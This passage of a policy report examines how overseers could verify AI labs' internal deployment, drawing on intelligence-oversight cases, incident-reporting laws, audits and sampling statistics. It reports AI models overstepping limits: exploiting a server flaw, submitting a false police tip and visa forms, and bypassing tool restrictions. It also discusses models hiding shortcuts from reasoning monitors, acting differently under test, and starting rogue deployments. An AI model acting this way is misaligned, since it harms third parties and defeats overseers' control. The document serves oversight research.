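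MI5 said that it had not understood the issues well enough until late 2018. The Commissioner, Sir Adrian Fulford, rejected this, finding that the Management Board had a clear view of the problems by January 2018. He called the failure to properly disclose them inexcusable. The tribunal was milder. It saw no evidence that any officer had tried to hide information, but called the silence "a serious misjudgement". It also held that ministers had issued warrants unlawfully between late 2014 and April 2019, partly because the Home Secretary had never asked how bad the problem was.

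The ten-day limit did not make MI5 report sooner. It was introduced in the 2018 code, and the ten days start only when the agency's own processes have "established" an error. For years, MI5 had established only that there was a risk. The tribunal's judgment dates the underlying duty to notify from 2016 in one passage and from 2018 in another, but MI5 was late under either date. A duty that starts with reasonable suspicion would have been harder to avoid. An overseer can also ask to see the organization's risk register and ask the person responsible for each red entry whether the risk has already materialized.

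The claimants argued that the whole system had failed because it relied on MI5 to report its own breaches. The judges disagreed, pointing to how forcefully the Commissioner acted once he knew. His response is good evidence that he could deal with a breach he knew about, but much weaker evidence that he would have found this one on his own.

### The NSA's forbidden searches

The NSA's "upstream" collection takes internet messages as they cross the network's main cables. Until 2017 it included messages that merely mentioned a target's email address, and some of those were between people inside the United States. In 2011 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court found that the NSA's handling of upstream data broke the statute and the Fourth Amendment. The agency then banned searches of that data using Americans' identifiers.

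Analysts ran such searches anyway. The NSA's Inspector General found them in a review of searches from the first three months of 2015, and the agency's compliance office found more. The government had told the court about some violations, but not how common they were. In September 2016 it asked the court to renew the programme. At a hearing on 4 October, government representatives did not mention either review. They told the court about the wider problem orally on 24 October and in writing on 26 October, the day the court would otherwise have had to finish reviewing the request.

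In her published opinion of April 2017, Judge Rosemary Collyer blamed the silence at the first hearing on an institutional "lack of candor" at the NSA. The court has not published an account of who at the agency decided what to withhold, or why. The NSA attributed most of the searches themselves to human error, but some of its search tools included upstream data unless the analyst opted out.

Even the October notice was incomplete, because the NSA did not know the full number. Its reviews had left out tools that could search upstream data but did not connect to its system for auditing queries. The FBI's participants filter created a similar gap in coverage.

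Rule 13(b) already required the government to report "immediately" on discovery, but the auditors who had discovered the problem do not write to the court. In the MI5 case, the British government accepted that MI5 as a whole counted as knowing anything in its documents. A notice duty for labs should follow the same principle, with the deadline running from when anyone working on safety, security or audit has the facts, whether or not they have told the lawyers.

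The court refused to renew the programme on the old terms and twice extended its review. In March 2017 the government proposed new procedures under which the NSA would stop collecting messages that only mentioned a target, and the court approved them in April. The NSA needed the court's approval every year to keep its powers, and the approaching deadline seems to have forced the disclosure. MI5 also depended on fresh warrants, but its managers feared losing them, which discouraged reporting. Annual approval helps an overseer only if the organization would suffer more from concealing a breach than from the breach itself.

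### What the AI laws require

Intelligence agencies must report broken rules. AI labs mostly have to report harm. SB 53 requires a notice of any "critical safety incident", which means one of four events:

1. someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them without authorisation, and this causes death or bodily injury;
2. a catastrophic risk, as the Act defines it, comes to pass and does harm;
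3. the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
4. a frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Under the first of these, if thieves stole a lab's most dangerous model, the lab would not have to notify California until somebody got hurt. The fourth is the only one that does not require harm, and it is the most useful for overseeing internal deployment. But it depends on the lab's own view of whether its model was deceptive and how much the risk rose. Neither American law requires a lab to give notice merely because it has broken its own safety framework. If engineers used a model for three months before the review the lab had promised, California could fine the lab for the breach, but the lab would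 not have to report it.

New York's amended RAISE Act closely follows California's list of triggers and shortens the deadline to 72 hours. Under the bill that the legislature passed in 2025, the 72 hours started once a developer knew enough to reasonably believe that an incident had happened. But when the governor's office announced the agreed changes that December, it said they started when the developer *determined* that one had happened. Weeks of investigation could separate the two, so a cautious lab would count from the earlier one.

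The EU's code covers more kinds of harm and sets a separate deadline for each. A company that signs the code agrees to report its model's involvement in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, in a serious cybersecurity breach (including theft of the weights) within five, in a death within ten, and in serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights within 15. It then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. California lets a developer amend its report but does not require updates.

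| Duty | Trigger | Clock starts when | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISC Rule 13(b) | Breach of the court's terms or the law | The government discovers it | Immediately | The judge |
| British code (2018) | Breach of listed safeguards | Internal processes establish it | Ten working days | Investigatory Powers Commissioner |
| SB 53 | Four critical safety incidents | The developer discovers it | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or police or another suitable authority for the 24-hour notice |
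| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Closely follows SB 53 | The developer reasonably believes, or determines, that it happened | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU code | Serious incidents | The company learns its model was involved | Two to 15 days, by type of harm | EU AI Office and national authorities |

In California, a large developer that fails to report can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In the EU, breaches of the underlying AI Act can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

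Nobody outside government can yet say how well these requirements work, because no official notice or summary of notices appears to have been published by early December 2026. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary every year, starting in January 2027, and New York's duty has not begun. The annual report by Britain's Commissioner must give the number of errors, how many he judged serious, and how many people he informed. Readers of California's first summary should look for the dates of discovery and notice, and for the number of incidents that involved internal use, since the state's reporting form must ask about such use.

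### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was doing an exercise that required it to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it submitted a tip form indicating that it might have information about a killing. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police then searched the site's records and found the tip, which the system had marked as spam and never forwarded to them. They objected to a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it. Anthropic notified them 81 days after the model submitted the false tip.

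Two days after telling the police, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The company's models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or payment, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". It had notified each agency and briefed the White House.

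The company withheld the names of the organizations, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, but some details came out through the government. Curi, Caputo and Fried reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (2026) that, according to a State Department official, an Anthropic model had submitted 20 visa applications, one in May and 19 in August, and the department processed none of them. A confidential notice could have given an overseer the full list of organizations without exposing them publicly.

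SB 53 was in force, but it almost certainly did not require a notice of the false tip. Nobody was hurt, and the model had not deceived Anthropic in a way that raised the risk of a catastrophe. Outsiders also can't tell whether Haiku 4.5 counts as a frontier model, because Anthropic has not published the computing power used to train it. The behaviour of the models that got round limits on their own tools comes closer to meeting the fourth trigger, but getting round a restriction need not involve deception, and Anthropic considered this behaviour much less severe than earlier incidents. If the law had applied, the 15 days would have started when Anthropic discovered the incidents, which according to the White House was in late September. Anthropic's disclosures between 7 and 9 October would have been on time, or nearly so.

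The RAISE Act would probably not have applied either, even if it had been in force. If it had applied, and its 72-hour deadline had been counted from discovery, the deadline would have passed by 3 October at the latest, before Anthropic told the police.

The false tip probably doesn't count as a "serious incident" under the EU code, because it led to no serious harm. The commands that a model ran on someone else's server are more likely to count, as a cybersecurity breach. If Anthropic or the AI Office judged that breach serious, and if the code covers internal tests on American websites, notice was due within five days of discovery, so by 5 October at the latest.

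Under a shorter deadline, the police would have learned of the breach a week or so earlier. Most of the 81 days passed before Anthropic knew there was anything to report, and a deadline that runs from discovery can't shorten that period. The company had been searching hard. In July it scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into outside systems. Anthropic explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the scan had missed a batch of transcripts. Staff noticed the batch in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, an outside evaluation group, and found a fourth break-in, which dated from January.

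Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most likely to involve the internet, and reported on 9 September that it had found no other case as severe. By then the false tip was seven weeks old. It may have been among those transcripts but less severe than what the company was looking for, or it may have been outside them. To address such delays, a law would have to require labs to search their logs at set intervals for listed kinds of behaviour, and to state in each notice what they searched.

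The White House responded with its own demand. On 9 October the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that President Trump set up to handle advanced AI, said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that this was not optional. This requirement would easily cover the Philadelphia tip. But the force did not define "incident", and Curi and colleagues noted that it specified no penalty for failing to disclose one. The force was still telling labs to report incidents when it began work a week later, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

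By November the force was urging federal agencies to limit the liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. That might help, since MI5's board papers show that its managers hesitated partly because of the possible consequences of an honest report. But the protection should cover only what a company reports in full and on time, so a company that waits until a journalist calls should get none.

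Neither state law requires a lab to notify the people or organizations its model has affected, though California's does require it to warn the authorities within 24 hours when life is in danger. The Philadelphia police found out because Anthropic chose to tell them.

### Training errors that weaken monitoring

A lab can also make a serious mistake that affects nobody outside the company. Suppose it penalises a model during training for taking shortcuts, and accidentally applies the penalty to the reasoning the model writes before it answers as well. The model could learn to keep taking shortcuts without mentioning them.

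This would be more worrying to an overseer than a spam tip. Labs monitor their models partly by reading this written reasoning, and a lab that made the mistake without noticing could keep assuring everyone that its monitoring worked. The error would not fit any of the triggers in SB 53, the RAISE Act or the EU code, because nobody would have been harmed and the lab, rather than the model, would have made the mistake. At most, a regulator might argue that the resulting model was deceiving its developer.

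A lab that found such an error could publish it voluntarily, and other labs could then check their own training for it. But the lab would choose which errors to publish, and outsiders could not tell how many it had withheld. A regulator who wanted to hear about all of them could add to the list of triggers any training error that makes a model's behaviour harder to monitor, and require notice when the lab first suspects it.

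## Getting access to systems, records and staff

When a lab files no incident notices, its overseer can't tell whether nothing went wrong, nobody noticed, or somebody decided to keep quiet. To find out, the overseer has to look inside the lab. It can read answers or extracts that the lab has prepared, watch staff use the lab's systems, search those systems itself, or keep inspectors on site permanently. Each step gives the lab less control over what the overseer sees and takes more time and money from both sides.

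### Written answers and prepared extracts

Written answers take the least effort and reveal the least. In July 2003 the CIA's general counsel told senior White House officials that the agency had waterboarded one detainee, Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, 119 times and another, Abu Zubaydah, 42 times. The true figures were 183 and 83, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Senate report says CIA repeatedly misled policymakers about interrogation program* (2014). The numbers sounded exact, and nobody who had only the answer could have known they were wrong. An overseer who must rely on written answers should ask who compiled each figure and from which records, so that somebody can repeat the count.

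The Justice Department's National Security Division (NSD) works mostly from extracts. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, the FBI sends it weekly logs of the searches FBI staff have run in two systems that NSD lawyers cannot enter. If a log entry doesn't explain a search, the NSD lawyers ask the FBI's internal auditors or email the employee who ran it, usually copying in the FBI's own lawyers. NSD lawyers also send questionnaires and interview staff about samples of searches that don't involve Americans. FBI employees don't have to record a reason for those searches, and they may have forgotten it by the time the questions arrive weeks or months later.

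Extracts let a small team read many entries, but they contain only what the organization records. The NSD's review missed the FBI's participants filter for that reason. The FBI's deputy director must also personally approve searches about politicians and journalists, but the Bureau tracks only the requests he approves. The Inspector General therefore had to rely on witnesses' memories to learn how often a former deputy director had refused. The former deputy director recalled several refusals, and another witness recalled "two or three".

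A lab could keep records of the internal launches its safety team approved but not of those the team tried to stop. An overseer who receives an extract from these records should ask what the lab does not record, get the database query that produced the extract, and occasionally watch someone rerun it.

### Inspections and direct access

In 2019, after MI5 disclosed its failure to delete data, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner sent inspectors and technical experts to the agency. They spent 48 days there over four inspections between March and September, according to IPCO's *Compliance inspections of MI5 complete* (2019). A member of the Commissioner's Technology Advisory Panel, a group of outside experts, examined the technical side. MI5 added automatic and manual checks and changed the system. In October the Commissioner concluded that MI5's use of the system was "now fit for purpose".

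The inspectors knew which system to examine and what was wrong with it. An earlier commissioner, who did not know about the fault, visited MI5 in November 2014 and came away satisfied. The number of days on site is therefore a poor guide to what an inspection would catch. IPCO's announcement does not list the tests that the inspectors ran, so readers cannot judge their conclusion. The Commissioner also wrote to every other organization that uses investigatory powers, asking each to review its own handling of data. This again relied on self-reporting, but the organizations now had a specific fault to look for.

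When an employee operates the system during a supervised inspection, they can stay on familiar screens. Inspectors can reduce this problem by choosing the employee themselves on the day and asking for unrehearsed searches. Direct access removes the problem, because inspectors can search the system themselves. Overseers in the Netherlands and Norway have sought or obtained such access to their intelligence services' systems. It lets an inspector follow a suspicion without telling the service what it is, and return to it later. But it does not reveal activity that the system never recorded, or a second system that nobody has mentioned.

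Inspectors also need to talk to staff, who can explain why a record looks odd or mention a tool that is missing from the documentation. But inspectors can't always insist on an interview. For its 2025 review of FBI searches, the DOJ Office of the Inspector General interviewed 26 people from the FBI and the Justice Department, but Dan Bongino, then the FBI's deputy director, declined a voluntary interview. The Inspector General decided that it did not need to try to compel him, an option that an overseer with no power to compel interviews would not have had.

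Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) has a legal right to full and timely access to information held by the bodies it reviews, including classified and privileged material. It reminds ministers of this right in the letter that opens a review, which is reproduced in NSIRA's *Review Template*. Since a legal right does not guarantee prompt answers, NSIRA also publishes an assessment of how well each department cooperated, based partly on whether its disclosures were complete and accurate. In one review of how departments share security information, NSIRA found that five met its expectations, while the immigration department only partly met them because of long delays.

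NSIRA assesses separately how well an agency cooperates and whether the agency's information can be verified. It reviewed cybersecurity work by the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), Canada's signals intelligence agency, including a case in which CSE continued an activity after the Intelligence Commissioner had determined that he could not approve it. CSE only partly met expectations for responsiveness, but NSIRA could independently verify the information that CSE provided, according to NSIRA's *Communications Security Establishment’s Network-Based Solutions and Related CS/IA Activities*. Reviewers of AI labs should likewise report how well the lab cooperated and, for each claim, whether they could verify it. For example, they might write that they checked the number of users against the access logs, but took the lab's word that no other team had a copy of the weights.

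Inspectors based permanently at a site can see what a scheduled visit would miss, such as a control that staff switch off on Friday and restore by Monday. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at nuclear power plants to make daily checks. Employees may also get to know a resident inspector well enough to confide a concern. But an inspector who spends every day with the operators may come to see things their way. A regulator can limit this risk by rotating its inspectors.

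### The Senate's study of CIA detention

An organization can gain power over overseers who work on its premises, as the US Senate Intelligence Committee discovered when it investigated the CIA's detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects. In December 2007 the New York Times reported that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of interrogations. The agency's director, Michael Hayden, told the committee that written cables were an adequate substitute and let its staff read them. The cables described far harsher treatment than the CIA had admitted to the committee, and in March 2009 the committee voted 14 to 1 for a full investigation.

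The committee's chair, Senator Dianne Feinstein, described the terms of access in *CIA Detention and Interrogation Report* (2014). The committee wanted the CIA to send the documents to the committee's offices, as agencies had done in earlier investigations. The CIA's new director, Leon Panetta, instead offered a CIA-leased building in northern Virginia with a separate computer network. The CIA's technicians would run the network but could not share information from it with colleagues without the committee's permission. Before releasing any of the 6.2 million pages, the CIA paid contractors to read each one several times, looking for unrelated documents and material that the President might want to withhold. The pages arrived without an index, and the committee's staff had to ask for a search tool.

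In May 2010 the staff noticed that some documents had disappeared. CIA personnel had cut off access to about 870 documents or pages in February and about 50 more in May. The CIA's people on site first denied this, then blamed the computer contractors, then said the White House had ordered it, which the White House denied. The CIA apologised. The February removal seems to have gone unnoticed for about three months. An overseer in this position should keep its own dated list of every file it receives, with a digital fingerprint of each, so it can tell at once if one vanishes or changes.

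The staff also found drafts of an internal CIA study, now known as the Panetta review, that acknowledged significant wrongdoing by the agency. Most of the drafts later disappeared from the network as well. In 2013 the CIA's official response to the committee disputed findings that its own drafts supported. The staff then took a printed portion of the drafts to a safe in the Senate. The two sides had agreed in 2009 that such pages would go to CIA reviewers first, but the staff blacked out sensitive names themselves instead.

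In January 2014 John Brennan, by then the CIA director, told Feinstein that CIA personnel had searched the committee's computers because they suspected that it had the review. Five employees, two lawyers and three technicians, had improperly accessed the committee's drives or caused others to do so, according to the CIA Office of Inspector General's *Summary of Report* (2014). CIA security staff had also run a keyword search of the Senate staff's emails on the network and read some of them. The agency had reported the Senate staff to the Justice Department for possible crimes, based on inaccurate information. The Justice Department declined to open a criminal investigation of either side. The 2009 agreement had promised the committee a separate network, but the CIA administered it, so the committee had to rely on CIA staff to keep that promise.

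Even so, the committee got enough records to test the CIA's claim that coercive interrogation worked. Its staff traced 20 cases that the agency had cited as evidence. Feinstein (2014) told the Senate in *Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation* that none of them supported the claim. In every case, the intelligence agencies already had the information from another source, the detainee's information had played no part, or the plot posed no real threat.

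The CIA's 2013 response accepted some of the study but disputed important parts of it, as Feinstein acknowledged. Republican senators agreed with Brennan's description of the study as a "prosecutor's brief", as quoted in MPR News' *Report says CIA misled Senate, White House on interrogation program* (2014). The committee conducted no interviews of its own, which left a serious gap in the study. The Justice Department was running a criminal investigation at the time, and the CIA would not instruct its employees to be interviewed. The staff used transcripts and summaries of earlier interviews, but they could not show an officer a cable that contradicted him and ask him to explain it. This weakens any judgment about why officials said what they did, but it matters less for judging whether their statements were true, because the committee could check those against records from the time.

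The executive branch also controlled how much the public could read. Its first redacted version of the summary, in August 2014, hid so much that the committee objected. After four months of negotiation, 7 per cent of the published summary was still blacked out.

### How much an outside audit of a lab can establish

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sorts outside audits of labs into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how confident the auditor can be in the conclusion. The auditor has partial access to a model's internals in a "grey-box" audit and full access in a "white-box" audit.

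| Level | Length | Typical access | What it can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an interface; a few internal documents; interviews with key staff | Undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access; samples of logs; records of computing use; interviews across the company | Problems outside the sample; hidden systems; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
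| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; several audit teams; short-notice inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Assurances about internal deployment are often negative, for example that no other model was running or that nobody outside one team had access. An audit at AAL-1 or AAL-2 cannot establish such a claim, because the auditors could miss a system the lab had not disclosed. An AAL-3 audit could catch most such omissions if the auditors can account for the lab's computing power. But in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged that the top two levels were not yet feasible, and that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 if heavy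 investment began soon. For now, auditors can report what they found in the systems they examined, but they cannot confirm that there were no others.

They also warn of "portfolio blindness", in which auditors correctly find that a lab's flagship product is well controlled but miss an internal tool with wider permissions. They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Their cost estimates are very uncertain. Several authors work at organizations that assess labs, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have some stake in demand for audits.

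### What outside reviewers saw in 2025 and 2026

Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access to a model as any customer. A few projects with government AI institutes had also tried access to models' written reasoning and to internal documents, and the American and British institutes had run pilots with companies. All of this was voluntary, the contracts were mostly confidential, and the companies had a good deal of influence over the timing, the scope and what the evaluators could publish.

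METR has had some of the deepest access. For its March 2026 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read an unredacted copy and other internal material. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". But it doubted that Anthropic's alignment tests would catch everything, because the model might behave differently when it recognised a test and the tests had already missed some minor misbehaviour.

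METR's next review examined Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of the same model causing a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, and it had written that none of them believed the model met the threshold for concern. Anthropic had disclosed that five at first gave other answers, and it had followed up with each of them. METR learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The survey's lowest option was a chance below 50 per cent, so employees who put the chance at 40 per cent and at zero would have given the same answer. METR (2026) concluded that the evidence did not support the claim, but still agreed with it.

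METR agreed because of its own test results, and because the public had used the model for months without credible reports of it automating dangerous research. An overseer of an unreleased model would have no such public record and would have to rely on the kind of internal evidence that METR found inadequate. The review also did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model.

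Anthropic wrote the claims, and METR picked the ones it considered most important. Anthropic decided which internal evidence to share, though it had answered more than two dozen of METR's questions during the earlier review. METR received only summaries of the follow-up conversations with the five employees.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the nondisclosure agreement between METR and Anthropic. Anthropic could redact sensitive information from the review or veto its publication, but did neither. METR could say if Anthropic had redacted anything. It was also free to tell people about the review while it was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if the review had never appeared. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but no veto. It also published two versions of the review, one of the report as METR received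 it and one that took account of expected corrections, so readers can see what changed.

METR announced in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that it would start assessing whole companies instead of single models. By June 2026 it had tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and received nonpublic information about how the companies used them, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without humans knowing.

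This review came closer to checking internal deployment than any other outside review described here, but it depended on four companies agreeing to take part, and a company that disliked a finding could decline next time. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* discloses that companies have given it free access and usage credits.

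### Auditors on the lab's own staff

A lab could also set up its own audit team. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a team that reports to the board instead of to the managers it audits. The team could start with policies and organization charts, then review internal reports, staff interviews and incident records, and finally logs and code. Gomez, Buick and colleagues favour a chief auditor on the lab's staff who brings in outside specialists, because employees can see the most sensitive material and outsiders add independence.

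They also compare how quickly different audits go out of date. Tests of a model become outdated quickly because people find new ways around its safeguards, while logging and access controls change more slowly. This suggests that an internal team verifying claims about internal deployment should spend much of its time checking whether the logs capture every use and whether access controls work. The EU's code of practice already requires signatories to make someone responsible for assuring the board that the company manages its risks adequately, but lets them choose who.

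The main weakness of internal auditors is that the organization they audit can weaken them without breaking any rule. The FBI's Office of Internal Auditing proposed useful policy changes and built tools that gave managers almost immediate information about searches. But the DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that it consistently had more than a dozen vacancies. In March 2025 its staff learned that it would become part of another division and lose its senior post, and its head resigned the next month. A lab's overseer should therefore receive the internal auditors' reports directly and hear in advance of any plan to cut their budget or replace their chief.

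### Theft, trade secrets, cost and staffing

Labs have good reasons to be wary of inspectors. Each inspector with access to a lab's systems is one more person a spy could bribe, and thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies, as Brundage and colleagues note. But checking internal deployment seldom requires a copy of the weights. Inspectors can learn most of what they need from job logs, access records and signed safety reviews, which they can read in the lab's building and leave there. They can also hold security clearances, as the Senate's staff did. The Senate's experience also suggests that the lab should not administer the computers where inspectors keep their notes.

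Inspectors can protect trade secrets in similar ways. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and refers to each unreleased model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even in private conversation. Only the researchers evaluating a model can see its outputs. New staff practise deflecting awkward questions, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses. This is METR's own description, though its measures have helped it earn an outside security certification. Companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors and potential buyers under strict terms. Reviewers can reasonably let a lab black out a specific secret if they can disclose that it did so, but a veto over the whole review goes far beyond what is needed to protect secrets.

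Audit fees are small for the companies concerned. A $1 million audit would cost 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue at which California's heavier duties begin. The demands on staff time may matter more. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner noted that MI5 had devoted substantial resources to the 2019 inspections. At the FBI, some witnesses told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that "audit fatigue" had made colleagues less willing to search Section 702 data at all. Researchers at a lab might avoid audits by moving their work to unaudited tools, so inspectors should take records directly from the systems where they can and question staff only about what the records leave unclear.

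The shortage of qualified inspectors is harder to fix. The NSD planned to review the FBI's four largest field offices every other year and the rest every three or four, then said it might have to reconsider because of staffing. At the same time, its lawyers and the FBI's internal auditors were both reading every search labelled as a U.S. person query. The Inspector General thought they could review more if they divided the work.

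An inspector does not need to understand everything. IPCO brought in a member of its technical panel for the MI5 system, and METR did not address a question about biological and cyber risks because it lacked the expertise. A small overseer could start with one engineer who can read a computing cluster's job logs and one investigator who knows how to interview people, and bring in a biologist when a lab makes a claim about biology.

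## Sampling records and estimating what self-reports miss

A lab's job logs contain far more entries than anyone can read, so an overseer has to choose which ones to examine. If it chooses at random, it can use the sample to estimate how often the lab breaks a rule overall. It can then check how many of the breaches in the sample the lab had already reported, and so judge how far to trust the lab's incident notices.

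### Reading every record or taking a sample

Reading every record makes sense when there are few of them, or when a single breach could do a lot of damage. In the year from April 2024, lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division (NSD) read all 9,089 searches that FBI staff had labelled as U.S. person queries, about 175 a week. They also read every batch job, because one bad decision there can cause thousands of breaches. The FBI approved only 27 batch jobs between June 2024 and May 2025. Nobody could have read all of the almost 3 million U.S. person queries that the FBI counted in 2021. The law required the full review only until 20 April 2026 at the latest, though the DOJ Office of the Inspector General argued that the NSD should continue it.

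The NSD took two kinds of samples from searches labelled as not involving Americans. It drew 498 searches at random from 45 field offices and seven headquarters units, which gave a fair picture of the whole FBI but included only about ten searches per office. It also reviewed 10,667 searches at 18 field offices and one headquarters division. Those reviews could reveal a particular office's habits, but their results don't necessarily hold for other offices.

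An overseer can also sample by risk, sampling more heavily where it expects trouble, but it must then correct for the oversampling. Suppose a lab ran 100,000 agent sessions (stretches of work by an AI model acting on its own), 5,000 of them with monitoring switched off. The overseer reads 500 sessions from each group and finds 25 breaches among the unmonitored sessions and one among the rest. These rates, 5 per cent and 0.2 per cent, imply about 250 breaches in the 5,000 unmonitored sessions and 190 in the other 95,000, for a total of 440, or 0.44 per cent of all sessions. Simply dividing the 26 breaches found by the 1,000 sessions read would give 2.6 per cent, about six times too high.

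Whichever design the overseer chooses, it should draw the sample itself:

1. Get the full list of entries from the system that creates them, and compare the total with an independent figure, such as the computing time the lab paid for.
2. Choose entries with a random-number generator after the period has ended, so that nobody knows beforehand which ones the overseer will read.
3. Have the lab preserve the chosen records that day.
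4. Count missing or unreadable records separately, and never swap them for easier ones.
5. Give some of the records to a second reviewer who hasn't seen the first reviewer's answers.

### The NSA's 50,440 transactions

In May 2011 the government told the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court that the NSA's upstream collection was picking up whole "transactions", which could contain many messages, including some that had nothing to do with a target. The judge had previously understood that the NSA's filters would keep out messages between people inside the United States, except in "theoretically possible" cases. He now wanted to know how many of these domestic messages the agency was collecting.

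The NSA had acquired more than 13.25 million transactions in six months, far too many to read. According to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion* of October 2011, the agency drew a random sample of 50,440, and its staff reviewed them by hand. About 90 per cent contained a single message. The other 5,081 contained several, and reviewers found that ten of those included at least one wholly domestic message.

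Ten in 50,440 is equivalent to about 2,600 in 13.25 million. With a count this small, another random sample might easily have contained five or fifteen, so the estimate was a range of 996 to 4,965 in six months. The court put the yearly figure at roughly 2,000 to 10,000.

The court's larger estimate rested on weaker evidence. When reviewers saw that a transaction held only one message, they stopped without checking whether it was domestic. When the court asked about these transactions, the NSA looked again but gave no estimate, arguing only that domestic messages should be no more common among them than among the bundles. The court therefore applied the rate for bundles, ten in 5,081 or 0.197 per cent, to the 11.9 million single-message transactions. This gave about 23,000 domestic messages in six months, or as many as 46,000 a year. That figure is an upper limit based on the NSA's argument,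 which nobody had tested by reading the messages.

Reviewers could not classify another 224 bundles because they could not tell who or where the user was. The NSA thought it reasonable to assume that none of these contained domestic messages. The court accepted that the number that did was probably small but refused to treat it as zero. If all 224 had contained one, the six-month estimate for bundles would have risen from about 2,600 to about 61,000. An overseer should always calculate this worst case, because it shows how much the result depends on the records that reviewers could not classify.

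The court ruled against the NSA's handling of upstream data that year because of the bundles and, according to Lawfare, ordered the government to correct the problems within 30 days. The government had disclosed the problem itself in a letter, but the sample showed that it involved tens of thousands of messages a year.

The opinion also puts the NSA's total internet collection under Section 702 at more than 250 million communications a year, about 9 per cent of them from upstream. Savage (2017), in *Don't cite the Prism v. Upstream collection numbers*, advises against repeating those figures. The court calculated its estimates of domestic messages from the sample and the count of transactions, not from those figures.

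### How many records are enough

If one session in 100 breaks a rule, a session picked at random has a 99 per cent chance of being clean. The chance that 300 random sessions are all clean is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. So an overseer who reads 300 random sessions and finds no breaches can be 95 per cent confident that the breach rate is below about 1 per cent.

If an overseer finds no breaches in *n* random records, the 95 per cent upper limit on the breach rate is about 3/*n*. This comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for the rate *p*. Solving the same equation for *n* gives the number of records an overseer needs to read to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one breach when the rate is *p*.

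| True breach rate | Random records needed for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one breach |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

These numbers barely depend on how many records the lab has, as long as the sample is a small part of the total. A lab with 10 million sessions needs a sample of about the same size as a lab with 1 million.

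When reviewers find breaches in a sample, they should report a range for the true rate. The NSD found four noncompliant searches in its random sample of 498, or 0.8 per cent. With so few breaches, the true rate could plausibly have been from 0.2 to 2 per cent.

Random sampling is a poor way to find a single disastrous event. If one session out of 10 million copied a model's weights to an outside server, an overseer reading 3,000 random sessions would have a 0.03 per cent chance of opening it. To catch such events, the lab needs an automatic check on every session, and the overseer can sample the results to see whether the check works.

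The calculation also assumes that the overseer draws records from across the whole lab. Suppose a lab has 50 teams and two of them routinely ignore a rule. An overseer who picks five teams at random will miss both offending teams 81 per cent of the time, even after reading every record the five teams have. The overseer would do better to read 60 records from each of the 50 teams, only 3,000 in all.

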